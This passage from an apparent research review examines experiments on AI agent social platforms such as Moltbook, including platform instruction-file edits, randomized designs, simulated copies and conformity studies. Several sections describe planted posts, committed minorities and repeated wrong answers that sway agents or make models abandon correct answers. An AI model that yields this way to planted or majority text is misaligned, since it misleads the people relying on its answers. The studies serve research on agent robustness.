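The correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. The 95% interval for the diluted effect runs from about 2.7 to 9.3 points, and dividing by 0.6 widens it to about 4.5 to 15.5 points. To detect the diluted effect as reliably as the full one, the researcher would need about 2.8 times as many agents (1 / 0.6²).

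Comparing only the 600 agents that missed the post with the control group would be a mistake, because those agents visited later, and agents that visit less often may also write less. Suppose that frequent visitors make up 40% of each group and have a 32% chance of writing about the theme if they read the post and a 22% chance if they don't. For the rest, the chances are 12% and 2%. The averages are still 20% with reading and 10% without, and reading still adds 10 points for both kinds of agent.

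If the frequent visitors all read the post before its removal, only 12 of the 600 other treated agents (2%) write about the theme. Comparing these 600 agents with the control group, where 20% write about it, gives an apparent effect of 18 points, almost twice the true size. The full treatment group has the same mix of frequent visitors and other agents as the control group. In total, 128 + 12 = 140 of its agents write about the theme, so the corrected estimate is still 10 points.

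The correction assumes that a late removal has no effect of its own. This would be wrong if an agent returned to answer the post, found it missing and wrote about its disappearance. The correction also assumes that treated agents don't pick up the theme from copies or from other agents' posts. If the effect differs between agents, the result applies only to those that missed the post because of the treatment, in this case the less frequent visitors. The platform company can avoid late removals by having its server check the assignment every time an agent requests a post.

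## Changing the instructions that agents follow

A platform company can change what it instructs agents to do as well as what they read. Experiments on people have no close equivalent, because few users read a social network's guidelines and none carry them out step by step. Moltbook's agents download a text file of instructions and follow it every half hour, so one edit can change the behaviour of thousands of agents by their next heartbeat. Operators can make similar changes on a smaller scale to the personality, base model and rules of their own agents.

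### How an edit reaches the agents

Moltbook had two instruction files, skill.md and heartbeat.md (the checklist for each visit), and later added a third, rules.md, which listed limits. An edit to heartbeat.md can reach an active agent at its next visit. An edit to skill.md may take a day, because the early checklist had agents check for a new version only once a day.

Changes to some instructions reach agents more slowly because agents keep their own copies. The installation text that Willison quoted had each agent save Moltbook's files on its operator's machine and write the interval between visits into its own task list. When the platform company shortened that interval in February, agents that had already joined would have kept to the old one until they updated their lists, which some may never have done.

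### Six edits in forty days

Zerhoudi and colleagues reconstructed the edits from 41 copies of the files that the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, saved between January 30 and March 5, 2026. They aimed to compare the seven days before each edit with the seven days after, but they had only four days of data after the last edit.

| Date | What the platform company changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
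| January 31 | Limited comments to 100 a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| February 8 | Limited agents in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new community | Actions on an agent's first day fell by 88% |
| February 14 | Told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
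| February 25 | Required agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became visible, and relaxed the advice on following others | Posts per day rose by 160% |
| About March 1 | Rewrote the checklist for visits | Posts per day fell by 48% |

These figures make the edits look powerful, but a lot else happened on Moltbook in the same weeks.

The server probably didn't enforce the January comment limit at first, although Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the limit had an effect which the later influx of agents hid. Li counted 118,199 comments by four accounts on February 5, when the limit would have allowed them 400. The comparison was also weak because the site had been open for only three days before the edit and went offline soon after it.

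After the February 5 edit, the share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. A wave of token minting that began the same week could explain the whole drop, so more frequent visits may have had little effect on it. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that minting made up 96% of posts on February 9, and that only 8.2% of minting posts ever received a comment. If 71% of the posts in the week after the edit were minting posts, and other posts were as likely to get a comment as before, the overall share would be 0.71 × 8.2% + 0.29 × 90.1%, or about 32%.

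The limits on new agents seem to have had the clearest effect. Average first-day actions per agent fell from 32.91 to 3.96, and the average number of communities an agent used fell from 1.42 to 1.04. Posts hardly changed, going from 3.78 to 3.57. If actions are posts plus comments, comments fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4.

The new limits don't seem to explain either number. If the server had rejected each agent's fourth post, the average could not have been above three. A limit of 20 comments also doesn't explain why agents wrote almost none. A better explanation is that a different kind of agent was joining. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counts 73,750 agents that posted for the first time on February 9, the day after the edit, when nearly all posts were minting commands. An agent that a script uses only for minting doesn't need to comment. The limits may have contributed,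 but the 88% is not a good estimate of their effect.

Other posts in m/general provide a rough comparison group for the cryptocurrency rule. Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Other posts therefore fell too, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, or 79%. If cryptocurrency posts had also fallen by 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The actual number was 18% lower, which is a more believable estimate of the rule's effect than 83%.

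On February 25 the platform company made two changes at once, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, and they conclude that the puzzle failed to reduce spam. But the share of posts that had passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, while the share still pending rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. Verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, and pending posts account for nine-tenths of the overall increase. If pending posts stayed invisible, as the rules intended, other agents did not see most of the increase. Some agents may have added to it by posting again when their first attempt did not appear.

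The March checklist put replying to activity on an agent's own posts first. It also included the lines "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy" and "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". Posts then fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to the second line. However, posts had nearly tripled the week before, so the drop may have been the end of that surge. The date of the edit is also uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues place it around March 1 but split the data at March 5, when the Wayback Machine first saved the new version, so the "before" period may include several days under the new checklist.

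### Enforced limits and advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints changed behaviour immediately, while agents ignored soft guidance until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Their main example is upvoting, which skill.md encouraged for weeks, though agents hardly ever upvoted comments. The share of comments with an upvote rose after upvoting became part of the checklist.

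The rise was from 4.4% to 4.8%, though, and the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The last posts and comments in the data had less time to collect votes, which could hide a larger increase. The same edit made replying to one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may have been too short for a change to show, but these numbers are weak evidence that an explicit step works.

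The six edits are hard to sort into constraints and advice. The cryptocurrency rule and the line about not posting out of habit were each a sentence in a text file, but Zerhoudi and colleagues treat both as hard constraints because large drops followed them. The comment limit was nominally a constraint but had no visible effect.

Whether the server enforces a rule is a more useful distinction than whether the rule is a numbered step or a general recommendation. If the server rejects every comment after the hundredth, an agent can't exceed the limit, however its base model interprets the instructions. A rule that the server doesn't enforce works only if the agent reads it and acts on it. It is still plausible that agents follow numbered steps more reliably than general recommendations, because an agent on a routine visit works through the checklist and may never open the file that contains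 the recommendation. But the Moltbook data provide little evidence for this.

### Serving two versions at random

Comparing the week before the edit with the week after can't separate the edit's effect from that of everything else that changed. On Moltbook, the other changes included a shutdown, a launch rush, a minting craze and further edits only days apart. A longer record before the edit would help show how much activity normally varies, but not what would have happened in the following week without the edit.

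The platform company could measure the effect of editing the instruction file by serving the old file to a random half of agents and the new file to the other half. Suppose agents write an average of ten posts in the week before the edit. In the following week, those with the new file write five and those with the old file write six. A before-and-after comparison would attribute a drop of five posts to the edit. But posting fell by four in the control group, so the new file reduced it by only one.

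An experiment with three versions of the agents' instruction files could test whether the form of an instruction matters. The first group's files would not mention upvoting comments. The second group's skill.md would include a recommendation to upvote comments, and the third group's heartbeat.md would include the same sentence as a numbered step. The researcher would count how many agents in each group upvote at least one comment within a week. With 4,000 agents per group and a usual rate of 10%, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about two percentage points. If only the numbered step raised the rate, Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion would be much better supported.

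To give agents different instructions, the server has to recognise which agent is requesting the file. The early instructions had agents download heartbeat.md from one public address, without the key that identifies them. The company could give each agent its own address for the file. Since the March edit, agents have also fetched a personal summary of notifications at the start of a visit, and the company could put the instructions there instead. Each agent should keep the same version throughout the experiment, and all of an operator's agents should get the same one. Logging the version each agent downloads would show which agents received the new text, but not which ones kept working from an old copy.

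Interference is a problem here too. If the new file reduces posting, agents with the old file will have less to reply to and may also write less. To estimate what would happen if every agent got the new file, the company would have to assign files to whole clusters of agents.

Randomizing the instruction file could also show why most Moltbook posts ended up in m/general. In all 41 saved copies of the file, every example of how to publish a post used m/general as the destination, so past edits can't show whether the example affects where agents post. Agents may have copied the example, or they may have gone where the others were. The company could put a different community in the example for a random half of agents and compare where the two halves post.

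### What operators can change

Agents use their operators' files as well as the platform's. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the main operator files on Moltbook: SOUL.md for an agent's beliefs and personality, the operator's own HEARTBEAT.md for its routine, and MEMORY.md for what it keeps between sessions.

Wilson and colleagues tested how much such settings matter by running 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. One agent had OpenClaw's default files and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its base model. Four others differed from it in personality, four in base model and four in operating rules. All had the same seven-step checklist for visits, and each completed about 400 sessions.

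| What varied | Shortest average text | Longest average text |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 9.3 words (Oracle) | 261.5 words (Explainer) |
| Base model | 95.6 words (GPT 5.4) | 215.9 words (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Operating rules | 66.2 words (Drifter) | 93.2 words (Ghost) |

The default agent averaged 91.9 words. Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality has the strongest effect on length, but the difference between Oracle and Explainer mostly reflects how extreme the researchers made the instructions. Oracle's file included the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", and Explainer's called for complete answers with headers or numbered steps. Without Oracle, the personality agents ranged from 84 to 261 words, a range not much wider than that across base models.

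The agents' behavior also matched their files closely in other ways. Oracle's file forbade questions, and Oracle asked none. An agent called Contrarian, whose file encouraged it to challenge consensus, used about one phrase of disagreement for every three sentences, compared with about one for every nine sentences from the default agent.

The study's weakness is that each condition had only one agent. Four hundred sessions give a good picture of how that agent behaved, but they aren't 400 independent tests of its settings. OpenClaw kept one continuing session per agent, so text from earlier visits could influence later ones. A habit that an agent fell into by chance on the first day could have lasted all week.

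Ghost had no memory between sessions and was supposed to be cautious, but it was active in 11 communities, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that without memory it could not become attached to particular communities. But Drifter had no memory either, and it used only five. Drifter's rules gave it more freedom, so perhaps caution and lack of memory together produce wide exploration. However, each condition had only one agent, so we can't rule out that a second copy of Ghost would also have used only five communities.

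Besides the intended setting, the conditions also differed in the prompt that started each session, which pointed the default agent to its personality file but the four rules agents to their operating rules. The default personality file permits disagreement, and all four rules agents disagreed less often than the default agent. The prompt, rather than the rules, may have caused them to disagree less.

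Running several agents with each file would show how much agents with identical settings differ. If they typically differ by about 30 words in average length, detecting a 30-word effect of a new file takes about 16 agents per version. Repetition is easier on a closed platform. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same world of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. They also swapped personality prompts or accumulated memories between agents in 20 pairs. Either swap moved an agent's measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, and swapping memories had a slightly larger effect. Memories partly record what an agent has read from others, so a file on the operator's machine can carry social influence.

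Wilson and colleagues did not measure their agents' influence on others. But two of their 13 agents, one running on Claude Sonnet and the other on GPT, talked to each other, so the conditions may have affected one another.

### Obedience that looks like influence

Changing an instruction file that thousands of agents use can easily produce what looks like a social trend. Moltbook first advised agents to follow others rarely and selectively, and later told them "don't be shy". If follows had then multiplied, someone who saw only the follower counts could have concluded that the community was growing friendlier. Similarly, Li, Li and Zhou suspect that changes in what Moltbook's agents write come from the base model or the initial prompt rather than from contact with other agents.

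Li found, however, that only 2.46% of posts matched the topics that skill.md suggested. The platform's files probably influence how often and where agents act much more than what they post about, which may depend more on their operators and base models.

Before concluding that a trend spread through agents influencing one another, a researcher should at least check whether the platform company edited an instruction file just before the trend began. Social influence should appear mainly in agents that have read one another's posts, but an edited file can also change agents that haven't. Researchers can check for edits in the saved copies of Moltbook's files, although these can miss changes made between snapshots and don't include operators' private files.

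Randomized instructions can separate the two causes directly. Suppose the platform company divides agents into groups that read only their own members' posts. It instructs 20% of agents in a randomly chosen half of the groups to write about their mistakes, and 80% in the other half. The remaining agents get files that don't mention mistakes. If 5% of these uninstructed agents write about mistakes in the first set of groups and 11% in the second, the difference of six percentage points must have come from what other agents did, because the uninstructed agents all had the same file.

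## Experiments on private copies of a platform

A private copy is a closed platform that researchers build and fill with agents they run themselves. They can apply any treatment and log everything an agent reads, remembers and writes, without help from a platform company or operators. No outside operator can restart an agent or rewrite its instructions during an experiment.

Researchers can also save the state of the whole platform and run it forward twice, once with an intervention and once without. This comes close to showing both outcomes, which nobody can observe together on a live platform. It also prevents interference between treatment and control, because agents in one run never read what agents in the other write. In the earlier example of a new phrase, comparing a run where every agent sees the phrase with a run where none do would estimate the full effect of 0.50.

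### A paired rerun, step by step

Suppose a private copy has 200 agents, and a researcher wants to know whether a post about keeping a log of mistakes leads other agents to write about theirs.

1. The agents post and comment for a simulated week, so that they have something to read and remember.
2. The researcher saves the posts, the votes, each agent's memory and instructions, and the order of the next visits.
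3. The researcher starts two runs from this saved state. One gets the post about mistakes, and the other gets a post of similar length on an unrelated subject.
4. Both runs continue for another simulated week.
5. The researcher counts the agents in each run that write about a mistake and subtracts one count from the other.

The simulation framework in *SocioVerse2* (2026) branches in much the same way. The new branch shares all history up to the step before the change, each agent resumes with the same memory, and the change takes effect before any agent looks at the platform.

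Suppose 31 agents write about a mistake in the treated run and 24 do in the untreated run. The post may not have caused the difference of seven, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A second untreated run might give 19 or 29. One different word in an early post changes what the next agent reads, and the differences between the two runs grow from there.

Giving both copies the same random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, removes only some of the chance differences between them. In the simulated market of *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), paired runs shared a seed, but it fixed only the starting conditions and the order in which agents acted, not what the models wrote. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes a further problem with simulations that take all their random numbers from one stream, as many do.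 A single extra draw in the treated run gives every later event a different number. It is better to derive each number from the event itself, such as agent 12's post in round 3.

*CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated worlds, measured how far reruns diverge, including placebo reruns that went through the same saving and reloading without a real intervention. Only 13.0% of the saved turns it compared were identical. The benchmark therefore compares each treated run with a fresh untreated rerun from the same save, rather than with the original, uninterrupted run.

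Repeated runs show how much of a difference is noise. If the count in the example varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 5, the difference between one treated and one untreated run has a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7.1, so a difference of seven from one pair is weak evidence. With 30 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 7.1 / √30, or about 1.3, and an average of seven would be convincing. Shared seeds can reduce the standard error further if they make the two counts in a pair rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the counts, it drops to about 0.9.

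The sample size is 30 pairs, not 6,000 agents, because all 200 agents in a run can influence one another. If all 30 pairs start from the same saved week, the result may depend on something peculiar to that week, so it is safer to save several starting points. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that branching from a saved state doesn't by itself prove causation, and that researchers must also state their controls and repeats.

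### A feed ranked by agents' votes

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* is a preregistered experiment from August 2026 by Rana Muhammad Usman and Dominic Williamson, who recorded their outcome measures and planned analysis before seeing the results. Each trial had 12 agents with different personas, half in favour of a proposal about platform policy, such as labelling AI content, and half against. In each of six rounds, every agent wrote a post of up to 180 characters, updated its stated opinion and voted on up to five posts by others.

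Usman and Williamson compared four conditions:

| Condition | What each agent saw after the first round |
|---|---|
| Topic only | No posts by other agents |
| Ranked feed | Five posts from the previous round, ranked by other agents' likes |
| One source | Four ordinary posts and one planted post, always from the same account |
| Four sources | Four ordinary posts and one planted post, from one of four accounts in rotation |

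The experiment tested four conditions, each with every combination of seven models, four topics and four seeds, for a total of 448 trials. Four of the models formed the main set, and the other three were larger versions analysed separately.

To measure whether agents came to write alike, the researchers compared the words in the 12 final posts of each trial, giving rarer words more weight. Similarity ranges from 0 for two posts with no words in common to 1 for two with the same words in the same proportions. The ranked feed raised average similarity by 0.0082 in the main set (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0121) and by 0.0109 in the larger models (0.0069 to 0.0151). The increase appeared for all four topics and six of the seven models.

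This was one of several secondary outcomes, and Usman and Williamson did not correct for testing more than one. A correction would hardly matter, because if there were no effect, the chance of a difference this large would be about 1 in 10,000 in the main set and 1 in a million in the larger models. But the effect is very small, and agents can use the same words to disagree.

The experiment doesn't show that ranking made the posts more alike, because agents in the control group saw no posts by others. The comparison therefore combines the effect of reading posts with the effect of ordering them by likes. Any five posts on the topic might have supplied the shared words. Usman and Williamson recommend adding a group that sees unranked posts. Even then, the effect of popularity might be unclear, because ranking probably gives all 12 agents nearly the same five posts, while a random selection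 would give each agent a different set. Agents in another group could all see the same five random posts. If their final posts were as similar as those under the ranked feed, common reading would explain the effect without any role for popularity.

The ranked feed also seemed to make some agents abandon their side. In the other conditions, the planted posts argued against one side. Among agents that started on that side, the share still on it at the end was 3.9 percentage points lower with the ranked feed. With six such agents per trial, that is about one more agent leaving its side in every four trials. Most of the drop came from one small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, where it was 12.5 points. In the larger models it was 1.0 point and could easily be chance.

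The main preregistered question was whether four accounts move opinion more than one. Outside a laboratory, four accounts usually also reach more readers, so Usman and Williamson kept exposure equal. In both conditions, 12 agents each saw one planted post in each of five rounds, or 60 viewings per trial. On an opinion scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved agents 0.057 further than one did in the main set (interval −0.009 to 0.125) and 0.040 less far in the larger models (−0.113 to 0.035). Neither difference is reliable, and any real advantage is probably small. This comparison doesn't show whether the planted posts moved opinion at all.

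The models had at most 14 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning turned off. More capable models, which agents on Moltbook often use, could respond differently.

### Conventions and committed minorities

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied whether agents can agree on a convention without anyone organising it. They repeatedly paired two agents at random from a population of 24 and asked each to choose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Agents saw only the results of their own last five pairings and didn't know that they belonged to a larger group. Every population still settled on a single letter, and populations of three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds.

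Populations could also develop a preference that their members lacked. With only the letters Q and M available, agents with no history chose each about half the time. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3 agents and all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The preference arose from how agents responded to failure. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be chance.

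They then added a committed minority, agents that always used the other letter, to populations that had already agreed. Ashery and colleagues report how many it took to make the rest switch:

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
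| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The table gives little support for a single threshold for agents, because the threshold varies with both the model and the letter. The models are not strictly comparable, though, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three pairings instead of five and their results come from three runs instead of ten.

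The zero for Llama 3.1 shows why a control run, one without the intervention, is necessary. Populations that started out agreeing on Q switched to M with no committed agents present. Without a control run, a researcher who added one committed agent and saw the switch would have credited that agent with converting the other 23.

The game also rewards agents for using the same word as another agent, while Moltbook offers no points for this. These thresholds are therefore more relevant to agents that have to coordinate than to agents that just read one another's posts.

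### Groups that stay where they were pushed

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed the reward. They gave 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and stated its own. Agents had no memory, even of their own previous opinion. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats versus dogs.

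Almost all the results fit one formula for the chance that an agent picks the first opinion:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

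Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If 40 of the 50 agents hold the second opinion, *m* is −0.6 and the chance falls to 12%. The group then moves further towards the second opinion and settles with about 48 agents holding it, although the model gives each agent a slight bias towards the first. When *β* is 2, a group can stay with the second opinion like this if *h* is below about 0.27. With a stronger bias, it always returns to the first.

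For the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups can get stuck. De Marzo and colleagues call such a group misaligned, meaning only that it has settled against the model's own leaning, for example by preferring dogs when the model leans towards cats.

They also added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On a question about gender self-identification, 35 stubborn agents moved the 50 others to the opposite view, and the others kept that view after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. An experiment that switches a treatment on and off for a whole platform could therefore fail on some questions, because the first treated period might change every later one.

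This also means that the average over repeated runs can be misleading. When 35 of the 50 Gemma agents started on the side that the model is biased against, some runs ended with nearly all agents holding one opinion, and others with nearly all holding the other. The average could suggest an evenly divided group, although no run ended that way. In such cases researchers should report the share of runs that end on each side, which is more informative than the average.

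### Six platform changes on simulated users

Other researchers use private copies to predict how people would respond to changes on a social network. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated 500 American users with personas drawn from a national election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. The feed contained five posts from followed users and five popular posts from others. The base model was GPT-4o-mini. Larooij and Törnberg ran every version of the platform five times.

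Without any changes, about 92% of follows were between users of the same party, and a tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of all followers. The most followed user had an average of 203 followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes:

| Change | Followers of the most followed user | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts instead of popular ones | 56 | Attention much more equal, but more of it for strong partisans |
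| Highly reposted posts shown less | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Preference for empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Less advantage for strong partisans and slightly more follows across parties, but attention less equal overall |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | Slightly more following and reposting |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | Little change |

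Showing the newest posts had an effect much too large to be noise. Inequality in follower counts fell from 0.83 to 0.51, on a scale from 0 (all users have equally many followers) to 1 (one user has them all), while the five unchanged runs ranged only from 0.82 to 0.84. The other effects are less certain. The preference for empathetic posts lowered the share of follows between members of the same party from about 92% to 87%, but one of the five unchanged runs also had 87%.

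Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or attempts to maximise engagement. But the unchanged version of their platform filled half of the feed with popular posts, and replacing those posts removed much of the inequality in attention. The simulation therefore supports their conclusion better for the division between parties than for unequal attention.

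Simulated users also couldn't leave. The program kept selecting them, and they posted and reposted at about the same rate whichever posts they saw. When Guess and colleagues showed real Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, those users spent much less time on the platforms. A simulation that leaves out this response can't predict how a new feed would affect people overall.

### An audit of 576 simulations

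*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), revised in September 2026, examined whether such simulations support the claims researchers base on them. The audit covered 576 studies from 350 papers and checked whether the agents differed from one another, interacted and had memory. It also checked whether the instructions pushed the agents towards the expected result, whether models could guess the study's aim, and whether the researchers compared the outcome with data on people. Of the studies, 91.1% failed at least one check.

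The auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models, which correctly identified the study's aim in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier check of 39 papers with older models, the figure was 50.8%. A model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the known result because it was in the model's training data. The audit doesn't prove that this happened in each study, because many of the original agents ran on older models that may not have recognised the experiment.

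The models also labeled 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents unnecessarily. That figure is less reliable because the models' labels agreed only moderately with those of human judges, and the models tended to flag ordinary personality descriptions.

More direct evidence comes from five experiments that the auditors reran with changes:

| Experiment | What the auditors changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
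| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents had to work out relationships from conversation | Share of groups matching the theory fell from 61% to 34% |
| Passing on a message | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Message drifted from the original faster |
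| Following the majority | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents talked instead of seeing friend counts | A few agents still had far more friends than the rest |

*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that group effects often vanish or reverse under better conditions. But most of these five effects only became weaker, and the last hardly changed. The results are still a good reason to distrust the size of an effect in a simulation whose instructions encourage it.

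### Wording that should not matter

Even neutral instructions can strongly influence the result. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate in a game where each could gain by betraying the other. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when given a plain description of their persona, but only 23.0% of the time when given a more descriptive version of the same persona.

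The new wording changed cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against opponents that followed a fixed rule, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also increased the effect of the wording for Claude and Gemini models, but slightly reduced it for a DeepSeek model.

Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times, so random variation doesn't explain these differences. More repeats with one wording would only have made the result for that wording more precise. Researchers should also repeat an experiment with several wordings. Ashery and colleagues tried two other prompts and again found that groups developed preferences.

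### Copies of people and copies of agents

How much these problems matter depends on what a copy represents. Larooij and Törnberg's agents stand in for people, so the results are useful only if people would respond similarly. In the audit, only 36.1% of the studies that could be assessed made an adequate comparison with data on people. Without that comparison, a simulation is better for choosing which ideas to test on people than for replacing those tests. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users in this way because experiments run through browser extensions or with platform companies are slow and expensive.

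Ashery and colleagues, by contrast, state that their agents do not stand in for people. Usman and Williamson also limit their conclusions to agents. If agents in these studies copy a majority more readily than people do, that is a finding about agents, not a fault in the simulation. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts such studies from its checks.

But applying the results to Moltbook still requires evidence that agents there would behave the same way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues listed everyone's opinion and asked for a choice, a format that models can easily recognise as a test of conformity. An agent on Moltbook has to infer opinions from a handful of posts and may never state its own. Agents followed the majority less when the auditors replaced a list of answers with a discussion, so conformity on Moltbook may well be weaker than De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured.

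The agents also differ. In all the experiments on conventions, opinions and feeds described here, every agent in a population ran on the same model, while agents on Moltbook run on several and, as *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) points out, follow prompts that their operators wrote. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* reports that many agents also have other work, such as coding or acting as personal assistants. These agents may post about that work regardless of what is in their feeds.

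Agents in a private copy can have less or more memory than agents on the platform itself. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues gave their agents no memory, while many simulations give agents detailed memories and social goals. OpenClaw agents can keep memory files, so Zerhoudi and colleagues overgeneralize when they say that Moltbook's agents have no persistent memory between sessions.

Researchers can make a copy more realistic by mixing models, adding memory files and using instructions that real operators have agreed to share. They can then check whether it reproduces known features of the live site, such as the large share of posts without comments. A copy could pass this check and still respond to a treatment differently from the live site. The only direct test is to run the same experiment on both. If added upvotes attract comments on the copy but not on Moltbook, researchers shouldn't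 use the copy to predict the effects of votes.

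## Measuring influence in what agents write

Whether a post seems to have influenced other agents depends partly on what the researcher counts. If a researcher plants a post urging agents to keep a public log of their mistakes, at least four things could change:

| Outcome | What the researcher would count |
|---|---|
| Copied wording | Agents that use a distinctive phrase from the post, such as "mistake log" |
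| Changed opinion | Agents that now argue for admitting mistakes and didn't before |
| Changed action | Agents that start keeping a log |
| Further spread | Agents that start a log although the server never showed them the original post |

Each can change without the others. For example, an agent can use the phrase "mistake log" while arguing that such logs waste time, or adopt the idea without using the phrase.

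Stated opinions and actions can also differ. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but picked the algorithm more often when they had to bet on one or the other. This was true even in the task where the algorithm was least popular (52.8%, compared with 34.6% for the human). The study tested old models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

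A model that changes its answer may still be working from its original premise. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted agents then all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Four open-weight models gave in between 8% and 90% of the time. When models gave in, the researchers looked inside them for the unmentioned country, Spain. In three of the four models, it appeared clearly more often than an unrelated country among the 100 words the model was most ready to produce.

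This doesn't necessarily show private disagreement, because a model that has just reread the question may simply work out Spain again. Ni and Zou call their finding a represented premise, not a belief. They also found that hiding one model's own earlier answer from it raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%. An agent that keeps a record of its past posts may therefore be harder to sway.

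Further spread is the hardest outcome to measure, because the researcher needs a log of what every agent downloaded. A post can also influence an agent that never saw it by changing the vote counts that the agent did see. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* points out that most conformity experiments show one model a fixed set of answers, which leaves out further spread.

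### Separating a text from its source

An agent that changes its answer after reading other agents' posts may be responding to the fact that agents wrote them or only to the text. To separate the two, a researcher can show one group of agents a text as another agent's post, a second group the same text as a notice with no author, and a third group the same text as a post attributed to a different kind of source, such as a person. A fourth group sees an unrelated text.

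Suppose 6% of the agents that see the unrelated text later write about their mistakes, compared with 13% for the notice, 15% for the agent's post and 14% for the person's. The notice's text then raises the rate by seven percentage points, and presenting that text as an agent's post adds only two more.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, ran a test of this kind on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read some added text and answered again. The table gives the share of correct answers that the models abandoned:

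| Added text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from six named peers, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of six experts | 79.4% |

The same answer had a larger effect when it was attributed to no one than when it was attributed to the numbered people. A researcher who compared only the numbered people with the request to double-check would have wrongly attributed 47 points to peer influence. Only attribution to the expert panel clearly increased the answer's effect, by about 13 points.

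The answer without a speaker still appears in a prompt, so a model may take it as the asker's view. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models still abandoned 67.7% of correct answers when the wrong one appeared in a "corrupted log". The figure fell to 15.2% when the repeated answer was an option that didn't exist. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated answer as evidence, whoever gives it.

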